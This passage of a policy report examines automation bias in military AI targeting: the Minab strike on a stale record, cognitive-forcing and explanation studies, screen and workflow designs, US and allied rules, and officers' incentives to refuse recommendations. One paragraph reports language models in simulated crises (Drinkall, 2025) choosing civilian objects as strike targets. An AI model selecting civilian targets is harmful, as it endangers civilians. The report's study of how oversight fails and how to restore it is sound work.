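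This weakens the view that giving a trained person the final say is enough protection, because training can't supply a missing fact. It also complicates the critics' view, because the officers who approved the Minab strike may have examined the file conscientiously and still found nothing wrong in it. The Vincennes incident is evidence against generally favouring what people on the spot believe, since the crew would have done better to recheck their own data.

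### Why famous failures do not give error rates

These four incidents are not a random sample, so they don't show that people make mistakes with machines three times out of four. Petrov became famous because he was right and the stakes were enormous, while the other three incidents are known because people died. Officers who correctly follow a warning or discard a false one rarely attract an investigation.

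Even with a complete list of failures, calculating a failure rate requires choosing what to divide by. The Defense Science Board's task force counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in the 2003 war, during which Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for about every 20,500 sorties. Patriot also engaged nine ballistic missiles, so two of these 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The first rate would matter to a pilot planning a flight and the second to an operator about to fire. Neither rate measures how often crews accept a wrong classification, which would require also counting the wrong classifications they caught.

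The same difficulty applies to Iran. The UN mission also blamed the US for a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day, though Central Command said in March that it had not struck the city. Two wrongful strikes among 1,000 targets would be 0.2%, but nobody has published a check of the rest, so the real share could be much higher. To estimate it, investigators would need to examine a random sample of the targets, including those nobody has complained about.

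## Screens and workflows that keep contextual judgement in the decision

At Minab and in the Patriot shooting of the Tornado, people elsewhere in the organisation had information that the person deciding needed. On the Vincennes, the information was on a display that was awkward to read. Designers can help with both problems because they decide what an operator sees, in what order, and what happens to anything the operator adds.

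A better design has to make people reject more wrong advice without making them reject more right advice. Making people more suspicious of all advice isn't enough, because when most advice is right, rejecting a slightly larger share of it can cancel out the benefit of catching more errors.

### Making people think before they see the answer

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick judgement to make the person think. Doctors and pilots use checklists and pauses for this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested it with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people in the United States photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

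Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Under cognitive forcing, they had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. Others had no AI. The table covers the first part of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove. The last row is an estimate calculated from the other rows and the AI's accuracy.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
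|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, seeing its suggestion at once lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and cognitive forcing recovered 19 of those points. But forcing made no significant difference over all questions, perhaps because people who caught more bad advice also turned down more good advice, as the last row suggests.

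That five-point loss could be chance. If it is real, and the rates stayed the same, forcing would raise accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. If a mistake on wrong advice counted nine times as much as a mistake on right advice, forcing would be worthwhile as long as the AI was right less than about 97% of the time. Rates measured on food photographs can't be applied to a targeting cell, but a designer there has to make the same calculation.

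Answering first did not do significantly better than waiting or clicking, though it alone leaves a record of the person's own judgement.

Waits and independent looks take time and use up goodwill. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 targets takes just over eight hours of staff time, and a five-minute independent look at each takes about 83 hours. In the food experiment, when the AI's advice was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding thought gained most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can add mental load and reduce performance. Tired analysts may also enter token answers.

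### What explanations do

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Many designers had hoped explanations would make the AI's mistakes easier to spot. The study used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain.

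More recent findings are mostly similar. Conti (2026), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Greater effort to verify the advice did reduce complacency. Explanations are therefore most useful when they give the operator something to check.

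Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave people a simulated task of choosing the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission. Participants judged the automated advice more accurately when the display revealed more of the reasoning behind it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a related experiment with such a display, designed partly in consultation with Australian Defence. The display showed how the software weighed each vehicle's capabilities and which vehicle it ranked first. An operator can compare those weights with the needs of the mission, whereas a fluent paragraph recommending one vehicle may offer nothing to compare. However, Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency can bias people towards agreeing with the advice.

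The largest military test had more favourable results for explanations. For "Black Box Warfare", Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if expected civilian harm was high, but that more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

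This is better evidence than the West Point figures that soldiers are wary of AI targeting advice, because it comes from far more people and a realistic interface. The researchers call the wariness algorithm aversion, but that term fits only if participants could see that the AI was the more reliable adviser. The gap may have disappeared because participants became equally willing to approve both kinds of advice, without getting better at telling a sound strike from a bad one. Bansal and colleagues' result points to that danger.

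### Confidence figures with a track record

A confidence figure helps only if it separates right advice from wrong advice. Software that puts 90% beside every label doesn't help an operator tell which labels are wrong, even if nine in ten are right. A raw score can also stay high when accuracy collapses, as happened with the experimental Air Force model.

The screen should show how often similar outputs were right in similar conditions. Suppose a model labels an object in fog with a confidence score of 0.9. Staff have checked 400 labels with that score in clear weather and found 360 right, but in fog they have checked 40 and found 24 right. The screen should show "24 of 40 right in fog" rather than "60%", because with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 45% and 75%.

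Experiments give little reason to expect a confidence figure alone to help much. In Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle task, adding confidence information did not improve the use of automation. In the food experiment, people who saw a confidence figure did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Perhaps operators can use a percentage to judge how much to doubt the advice, but not to decide what to look at.

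A track record also requires somebody to find out the truth about past cases, which is slow and often impossible in war. If staff define conditions too narrowly, such as fog over snow at dawn, they may have only three cases, which is too few for a usable rate. An enemy who changes camouflage can make last month's record useless. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (2024) treats the choice of such figures as part of designing the decision. Its examples are notional. In one, a person using a disaster-relief system sees both the AI's prediction and its self-assessment before deciding.

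### The age and source of every input

The people who approved the Minab strike relied on a record that was years out of date. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes the strike as an example of what happens when old or incomplete intelligence enters systems built to turn it quickly into operations. Displaying the date of the intelligence beside the target gives the operator a reason to stop when the intelligence is old, even if nothing else on the screen looks odd.

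The screen should show when somebody last observed the fact that makes a site a target, rather than when the record was last updated. If a clerk corrects the spelling of the site's name in 2026, the database may show a 2026 update although the image behind the record dates from 2019. The screen should also show where each item came from, so that users don't mistake five entries copied from one report for five sources.

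A record of a military site can become too old to rely on even if no report contradicts it. If 2% of sites change use each year, roughly 13% will have changed after seven years. A force that considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a missed target should refuse a recommendation once the chance of error reaches 10%. With these invented figures, a record would reach 10% in its sixth year.

Old databases often lack the necessary dates, so someone would have to trace the original images and reports. Another likely problem is that most records will turn out to be old. If 800 of 1,000 targets carry an orange warning, operators will soon stop noticing the warnings. The force then has to update the records, which a display can't do. The tools that Palantir added to Maven after the strike may help find the worst records.

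### Looking for evidence against the target

Some doctors have to name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis. A targeting workflow could similarly require an analyst to ask what a site would look like if it were now a school, clinic or home, and then search for signs of that use, such as a website, play markings or a separate public gate.

This search is useful because either result is informative. In the earlier example, the seven-year-old record left a 13% chance that the site had become civilian. Suppose the search finds civilian signs at 80% of sites that have become civilian and at 5% of those that are still military. If it finds such signs, the chance that the site is civilian rises to about 71%. If it finds none, the chance falls to about 3%, and the officer has a better reason to accept the recommendation.

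Software could do much of this work. An article in War on the Rocks proposes an AI "red team" that continuously tests each targeting recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This critic needs sources that the first system lacked, or it will repeat that system's mistakes. The critic also needs to be tested. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises. All three language models chose some civilian objects as targets, but Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. These are older models and they acted as commanders rather than critics, but differences that large suggest that the choice of critic matters.

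The direct evidence for making people look for contrary evidence is more limited than it may seem. The 2026 paper on AI-assisted writing reports that asking users why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance. It appears to describe the food experiment, but none of the three interventions reported for that experiment included that question. A hurried analyst may search for ten seconds and write "nothing found", so the log should record the search terms and sources.

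### Extra review and abstention

A force can save the slower steps for cases where they are most likely to change the decision. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this as a way to limit the annoyance of cognitive forcing. If a full review takes two hours, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours. If 150 of those targets have old records, disagreements between sources or high expected civilian harm, reviewing only those takes 300 hours.

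Rules that select targets for review can fail when the database is wrong. A rule that sends every target near a school to review will miss a school that the database lists as a barracks. An expected casualty count based on the same entry will also be too low to trigger a review. At least one trigger therefore has to work even if the classification is wrong, and the age of the latest image would be a good one. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the targets that no rule selected. Sampling five per cent of the other 850 targets would add about 85 hours of review and give an estimate of how many bad records the rules were missing.

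The software can also withhold a label when an image falls outside the conditions in which developers tested it. Unlike deferral, this doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a decision-support system. A designer can build those limits into the software, so that it displays "not tested here" when an image comes from outside them.

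A model that does badly in fog would make fewer mistakes if it abstained there, but people would then have to handle those images, probably the hardest ones, without it. An enemy who learns the model's limits may also try to trigger an abstention, for example with smoke. And a list of tested conditions can't include a change that nobody has thought of.

### Ground reports and the reasons for overrides

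Operators can usually type a comment somewhere, but the comment is useful only if it changes something. A useful field for ground reports would let operators record who saw what, where and when. Submitting the report would immediately change the recommendation's status and attach the report to the record that every later user will open. Neither happened with the analyst's 2019 observation about the school.

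A report entered in this field should suspend the recommendation and prompt a check rather than delete the target. Witnesses make mistakes, and an enemy could falsely report children at every missile depot. If a report is false, the force then has to recheck the target but doesn't lose it permanently. The software also has to mark the report as already included in its probability, so that an officer who reads it doesn't lower the probability a second time.

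Recording the reason for each override also helps staff learn whose doubts to trust, and about what, if they later find out what was true. Suppose they check 50 refusals made because of old imagery and find 40 justified, but find only 15 justified out of 50 made because a vehicle's shape looked wrong. They could then fix the outdated records and improve training on vehicle shapes. The list of reasons should include "can't say why", since experts sometimes notice a real danger before they can describe it.

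Staff must also check a sample of accepted recommendations. Otherwise the log will show how often refusals were wrong but not how many accepted recommendations were wrong. Someone also has to schedule another look at the sites of refused strikes.

CSET recommends documenting both system flaws and user mistakes, and Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed. War on the Rocks points to the review of a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what analysts saw and assumed. Without a log of the AI's output and the operator's reason, investigators can't reconstruct an AI-supported strike in the same way. But if operators expect the log to be used against them, they will write whatever is safest for themselves.

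### In the Moment

Some disagreements between a person and an AI are about values, not facts. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, started the In the Moment programme to address this. According to DARPA (2022), the programme deals with difficult decisions that have no agreed right answer, and it aims to measure how closely an algorithm matches trusted human decision-makers. Its first subject was medical triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first.

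DARPA (2023) chose Kitware and Parallax to build the algorithms and CACI to evaluate them. Researchers first infer a medic's priorities from choices in short scenarios. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), for example, each scenario offers answers that reflect a high or low level of one attribute, such as risk aversion. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), a language model then scores the options for a new case against such attributes, and a separate statistical step makes the recommendation.

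*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical staff, drawn from a group of mostly combat medics. The staff saw decisions by an AI matched to their own priorities, an unmatched baseline and an AI with opposing priorities. These priorities included how much a medic favours patients from their own unit and how much they lower the priority of someone responsible for the incident.

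Closer alignment correlated only weakly with higher trust (0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together), accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time.

These results measure trust and willingness to delegate. They can't show that patients would do better, because the scenarios had no right answer. A medic who unfairly favours their own unit may well prefer an AI that does the same. Matching a medic's priorities also doesn't give the AI missing facts. An AI with a medic's exact values would still send the ambulance over a bridge that had collapsed an hour earlier if it had no report of the collapse.

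British researchers ran a related trial in October 2025, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory. Medics reviewed the decisions of a supposed lead medic and learned only afterwards that it was an AI, which should stop their opinions of AI from affecting their answers. When Dstl described the trial in March 2026, the analysis was still to come.

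In the Moment has since moved further from keeping people in each decision. Its second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity and aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation", according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions, up from 60%. That would be progress only if the delegated decisions were at least as good.

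### An old record and a report of children

Studies with military personnel have tested two of the ideas described here: more detailed information, in Israel, and alignment, in the triage work. The experiments at West Point, in Australia and in Israel did not compare answering before seeing the AI's recommendation with answering after, or test data-age displays, a required contrary search, selective review, abstention, ground-report fields or checked override logs. The case for these features rests on the incidents, on arithmetic and, for answering first, on evidence from civilians choosing food. The design below combines these features in an invented case.

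A database lists a walled site as a barracks. The latest image supporting the entry is seven years old. Planners have proposed striking the site the next day. A resident tells a patrol that children go in every morning, and a soldier enters this in the ground-report field. The target screen then reads:

| Line on the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Recorded use | Barracks |
| Last observed | Seven years ago, one satellite image |
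| Ground report | Children entering by the east gate each morning; resident, through a patrol; yesterday, 16:10 |
| Recommendation | Hold. Changed from "strike" after the ground report |
| Expected civilian deaths | No estimate while the use of the site is in dispute |
| Contradiction | Open. Duty target officer to answer by 20:00 |

The software leaves the casualty estimate blank because a figure based on an empty barracks would be falsely reassuring. The hold is based on the probability that the site is still military. Given the record's age alone, there is a 13% chance that the site is now civilian. If a patrol would hear such a report at 60% of schools and at 3% of sites that are still military, the report raises that chance to about 75%. The remaining 25% chance that the site is military is far below the 90% needed for a strike if a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target.

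The steps are:

1. An analyst who has not seen the classification looks at the old image and the report and records what she thinks the site is.
2. The screen reveals the database entry and the recommendation, and she notes whether she agrees.
3. The duty target officer, who is responsible for the record, takes over the contradiction. He can't close it by citing the same entry or the same image. He needs evidence from after the resident's report, or a reason why the report concerns another place.
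4. He requests a new image, and a second analyst searches for signs of civilian use.
5. The officer enters his answer and the evidence for it. The approving commander sees both, beside the analyst's first judgement.
6. If nobody answers by 20:00, the question goes to a more senior officer and the hold remains.

These steps also help fulfil the legal duty to verify targets, which *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* traces mainly to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

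If the new image shows a playground and the second analyst finds the school's website, the target comes off the list and the officer's answer goes back to the shared database.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Barracks | School |
| Evidence | One image | New image, website, resident's report |
| Last observed | Seven years ago | Today |
| Earlier classification | Current | Kept, marked as replaced, with the date |
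| Reason for the change | None | Ground report, confirmed by image |
| Other targets using the old entry | Not listed | Two, sent for review |
| Next check | None | Within 12 months |

The last two fields protect people beyond this site. Planners may have used the barracks entry to judge a neighbouring building, and the school may move or close. Keeping the old classification lets an investigator see what earlier planners believed.

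The image might instead show that the children are going to a clinic next door and that armoured vehicles still fill the yard. The site then remains a military target, with a new date. Staff include the clinic when they calculate the expected civilian harm, and might recommend a night attack. An officer would have rejected correct advice by deleting the target on hearing about the children, or missed the clinic by ignoring the report.

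### When time is short

All these steps take time, and delay can kill the people a strike is meant to protect. War on the Rocks acknowledges that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. A screen that made pilots generally reluctant to use their automated tools could also lower their performance. In a study of US Army aviation by USAARL, the army's aeromedical research laboratory, 10% more use of automation was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher, although it did not make the work feel any lighter.

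However, much of the checking can happen before the crisis. Suppose a force keeps 5,000 fixed sites on its target list. Spending half an hour checking each site once a year would take 2,500 hours, a little more than one analyst's working year. At the same 2% rate of change, no record would then have more than about a 2% chance of being out of date, compared with 13% for a record left unchecked for seven years. Analysts would therefore have fewer contradictions to resolve during the crisis.

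The remaining checks can depend on the case. If a drone is watching a launcher, the launcher's record is only seconds old, so the age rule adds no delay. For most buildings, there is time to get a new image. A crew facing an incoming missile should never see a form asking for alternative hypotheses.

This division of cases doesn't remove every conflict. A launcher may park beside a building whose record is seven years old and be ready to fire in five minutes. A drone overhead may be able to look at the building in that time. If there is no drone, no screen design can provide a current image of the building, and the officer has to choose between a possible wrongful strike and a possible missile attack.

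For such cases the workflow needs to let staff skip a check and enter a short reason then or immediately afterwards. The record of skipped checks would also show whether staff were skipping them only in emergencies. If they skipped checks for 40% of the buildings on a planned strike list, the plan would be allowing too little time for them.

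## Training, authority and rules that let people refuse a recommendation

A log can show that staff keep skipping checks, but only someone with authority can change the plan. A well-designed screen does little for officers who have no power to delay a strike, or who damage their careers by delaying one. US, British and NATO rules all require human judgement over the use of force, but contain much less about the working conditions that make such judgement possible.

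### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a department summary, a weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise its use must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

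The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so an officer who thinks a review was too short can't point to any minimum in it. The vagueness is deliberate, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations. The right level depends on the weapon and the setting, since a ship's crew may have seconds to judge an incoming missile while planners may have weeks to judge a building. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for repeating the phrase without making it clearer.

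The directive also leaves out much of the software that influences targeting. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, but it barely addresses how the operator selects them. Suppose Maven recommends a building, an officer approves it after ten seconds, and a cruise missile flies to the coordinates. The missile satisfies the definition because a person selected the target. The software that recommended the building is not a weapon, so the design rule doesn't cover it. The officer still has a duty of care and has to meet it with whatever information the software provides.

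CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's design and testing requirements would then apply to it. It is hard to decide which other software should count, because weather forecasts and fuel records also influence strikes. A workable limit might be to include only software whose output names, ranks or clears a target.

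In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a review every year after that. There is no public report of a revised directive, although the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it. The memorandum also orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems, which could cover targeting software, but it doesn't order the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support.

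Senator Mark Kelly put a provision into the annual defence bill that would ensure humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The commanders at Minab already had formal authority, however, so such a provision would not by itself prevent a similar strike.

### Allied wording and the UN talks

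Allied forces use similar phrases. According to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility. An officer could comply with any of these whether the review took ten minutes or two hours.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, addresses the problem more directly because it covers military AI in general, including decision support. It says states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their capabilities and limits, so that they can make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally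 binding, and training can help an officer recognise a doubtful recommendation but doesn't give them the time or power to act on that doubt.

The UN talks have moved slowly. The group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons works by consensus. It meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of weapon. The UN had called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In September 2025, according to The Cove, 42 states told the group in a joint statement that they supported opening negotiations based on its draft text. By the summer of 2026, according to Just Security, the talks had made modest progress but had not met their core goals, partly because governments disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The group was due to report to a review conference in November. Even a treaty would probably not cover decision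 support, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without a person.

### The legal duty to verify and take precautions

The law of war already covers AI-supported strikes, whatever category the software belongs to. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the main duties. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts that it must take feasible precautions. The right-hand column gives examples of what each duty might involve when software recommends the target.

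| Duty | Example with an AI recommendation |
|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Look for recent evidence from a source the software did not use |
| Choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm | Strike a depot at night if people work nearby by day |
| Don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Find out what the software's casualty estimate assumes about who is inside |
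| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian | Stop an approved strike when a patrol reports children |
| Warn civilians if circumstances permit | Decide whether a warning is possible; a high ranking doesn't remove the duty |
| Choose the less dangerous of several targets with a similar military advantage | Compare the recommended bridge with one outside the town |

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including the military ones. An air-defence crew with one minute to decide therefore has to check much less than a staff with a month. A force that chooses when to start a campaign will find it harder to argue that checking a recent image was not feasible.

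The duty to cancel an attack lasts until the weapon can no longer be stopped or diverted, and it extends to the people who carry out the attack. It is hard to fulfil unless someone at each stage has the authority and the means to stop the attack.

### Authority to stop and the price of refusing

An order for a strike should name the officer who may halt it and the more senior officer who may lift the halt. Otherwise, each person can assume that somebody else will object. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns of an accountability gap when AI takes part in value judgements, because legal and moral responsibility may then fall on different people. Naming an officer narrows this gap only if that officer could really have refused.

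Paperwork can make refusing harder than approving. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up the supply of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a joint task force. The memorandum doesn't concern AI recommendations, and its purpose is sensible because troops without the equipment are exposed to drones. A similar rule for recommended targets would push officers towards approval unless approvals also needed a signed reason.

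A hypothetical calculation shows how strongly career incentives could push officers to approve strikes. Suppose approving a wrongful strike does 100 units of damage to an officer's career if investigators look into it, which they do one time in ten. Refusing always does two units of damage through paperwork and lost standing. The expected damage from approving is then ten units times the chance that the recommendation is wrong, so an officer who thinks only of their career will refuse when that chance is above 20%. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the force should want officers to refuse when the chance is above 10%. The officer will therefore approve recommendations with a 10% to 20% chance of being wrong, which the force should want refused.

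Either halving the penalty for refusing or investigating twice as many wrongful strikes would lower the officer's threshold for refusal to 10%. If there were no penalty, the officer would refuse at the slightest doubt. It therefore makes sense to ask officers for a reason when they refuse, and to check later whether it was sound.

Commanders should not judge an officer's reason for refusing a recommendation by the outcome alone. If an officer refuses targets that each have a 15% chance of being civilian, about 85 in every 100 will turn out to be military. A commander who marks the officer down for those 85 refusals is punishing them for applying the right threshold.

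### Staff who don't answer for the number of strikes

The people who check targets also need superiors who don't judge them by the pace of the campaign. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one before the war with Iran, and commanders had not involved it in planning. The Pentagon's central office for responsible AI is also short of staff.

The evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out its own principles for responsible AI. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the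 rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to help parts of the department solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February, or 126 for each of the three people in the division. That ratio overstates the shortage, because the military services and agencies do much of the work themselves. The division doesn't review individual strikes, so seven more people there would not have caught a particular bad target, though they might have helped the teams building the software.

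GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the department's six tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after delivery. Some projects were at an early stage, and results from ten selected projects can't be used to estimate a rate for all 378. If nobody tracks a system's errors in use, an operator who doubts a recommendation has no recent record of errors to support refusing it.

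Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out that the memorandum containing the tenets does not have the force of a department instruction. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

Some of the delay predates the present administration. The DoD Inspector General found in 2024 that the department's AI policy and the plan for carrying out its AI strategy were already overdue. Democratic lawmakers nevertheless blame the department for putting adoption ahead of governance. They wrote to defence officials in September 2026 that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations, according to Briseño (2026) in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

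### Exercises with planted errors and surprising truths

NSPM-11 orders a curriculum to teach national security staff what AI can and can't do. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that service members must learn to recognise when they shouldn't hand a decision to a machine. Lessons about AI alone may not teach them this. The West Point cadets probably resisted wrong advice partly because they could recognise the aircraft, so practice in the task itself matters too.

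Exercises can provide this practice if staff plant errors in the AI's output. They should also plant recommendations that are correct but surprising, such as one that identifies a missile launcher inside a car wash. Suppose they plant 20 of each. One officer rejects 18 of the errors and 16 of the correct recommendations, while another rejects 14 of the errors and three of the correct ones. The second officer is much better at telling wrong advice from right, but a score based only on errors caught would favour the first, who rejects almost anything odd.

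Some planted errors should look ordinary, such as a school listed in the database as a barracks, because an officer who searches for oddities will miss them. The planted errors should also be rare and unannounced, or officers will check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift.

The test can also show whether officers who find the error keep objecting under pressure. After an officer objects, someone playing a senior commander can press for approval because aircraft are running out of fuel. If officers give way, more training in spotting errors won't help, and the force has to look at how its commanders treat objections.

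Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert. A military force can't safely do the same with a live target list, because a planted target that nobody recognised as fake might lead to a real strike. It can use old cases instead, if investigators know the right answers.

### A named owner for the data

Nobody appears to have been checking that the Minab record was current. Palantir denied responsibility for the data in Maven, while some staff expected Maven to catch stale records. A contract can assign each dataset to a named officer and list the checks the software does and does not run. The officer would be responsible for dating the entries, correcting them and telling users about known faults. An analyst who noticed a change at a site would then know whom to tell.

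The counter-drone memorandum gives every hurdle in the approval process an owner, a deadline and a way to escalate it if the owner doesn't act. A force could do the same for each disputed target record.

Recent Pentagon rules for AI-assisted software development offer another model. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, and suppliers must let designated authorities audit their services, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. People must review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These rules apply to writing code, not choosing targets, but they show that the department can include such requirements in its procedures.

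NSPM-11 directs agencies to prevent suppliers from materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, so the data owner could find out which version a unit was using when an error occurred. The owner also needs access to the underlying reports and staff to check the records. An officer responsible for 5,000 records without that staff would be blamed for errors they could do little to prevent.

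### The defence's reply on speed and deterrence

Defence officials reply that an enemy won't wait for these measures. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said on 30 September 2026 as he announced a new command for autonomous systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In his counter-drone memorandum, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The White House adds that competitors deploy military AI with little regard for human oversight.

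Deterrence strengthens the argument. On this view, a slow process can help start a war as well as prolong one, because an enemy that expects the United States to spend hours reviewing each response may risk an attack. It has less to gain from attacking if it expects its missile launchers to survive only a few minutes after firing.

Most of the conditions that let people refuse a recommendation do not slow a response, because a force can name the officer with authority to stop, run exercises and correct its records long before a crisis. If reviewers hold 50 of 1,000 planned targets for 12 hours, strikes on the other 950 still go ahead on time. An enemy seems unlikely to start a war because of that delay.

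The reply is stronger when a few targets matter much more than the rest. Holding back a strike on one command post could change the first hour of a war, and an enemy who knows the rules might put its command posts beside schools. But a force that responds within minutes has less time to discover that a warning was false, which was the danger during the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

The Pentagon could use its plans for the new Autonomous Warfare Command to settle early who may stop an autonomous system, and on what grounds. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The milestones Vincent reports include career fields for robotics, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander.

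### What outsiders could check

GAO, an inspector general or a congressional committee could examine much of this without reassessing each strike. The easiest check is to count filled posts, although a fully staffed office may have no influence. Inspectors with access to classified records could also compare override rates, review times and audit logs.

Override rates are tempting to publish but easy to misread. The table shows four hypothetical headquarters that each receive 1,000 recommendations.

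| Headquarters | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Wrong recommendations among the overrides | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| C | 250 | 200 | 190 | 60 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A and B both override 5% of recommendations, but A's officers catch 80% of the wrong ones and B's catch only 10%. C overrides 40 times as often as D. C's officers catch 76% of the wrong recommendations, but they still approve more wrong ones than officers at A, B or D because their software is so poor. If a ministry set an override target of 5%, officers at D would have to reject 45 sound recommendations to meet it.

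A sudden change in the override rate is more informative. If overrides fall from 6% to 1% in the week when the number of daily targets doubles, and nobody has updated the software, inspectors have a good reason to check the logs.

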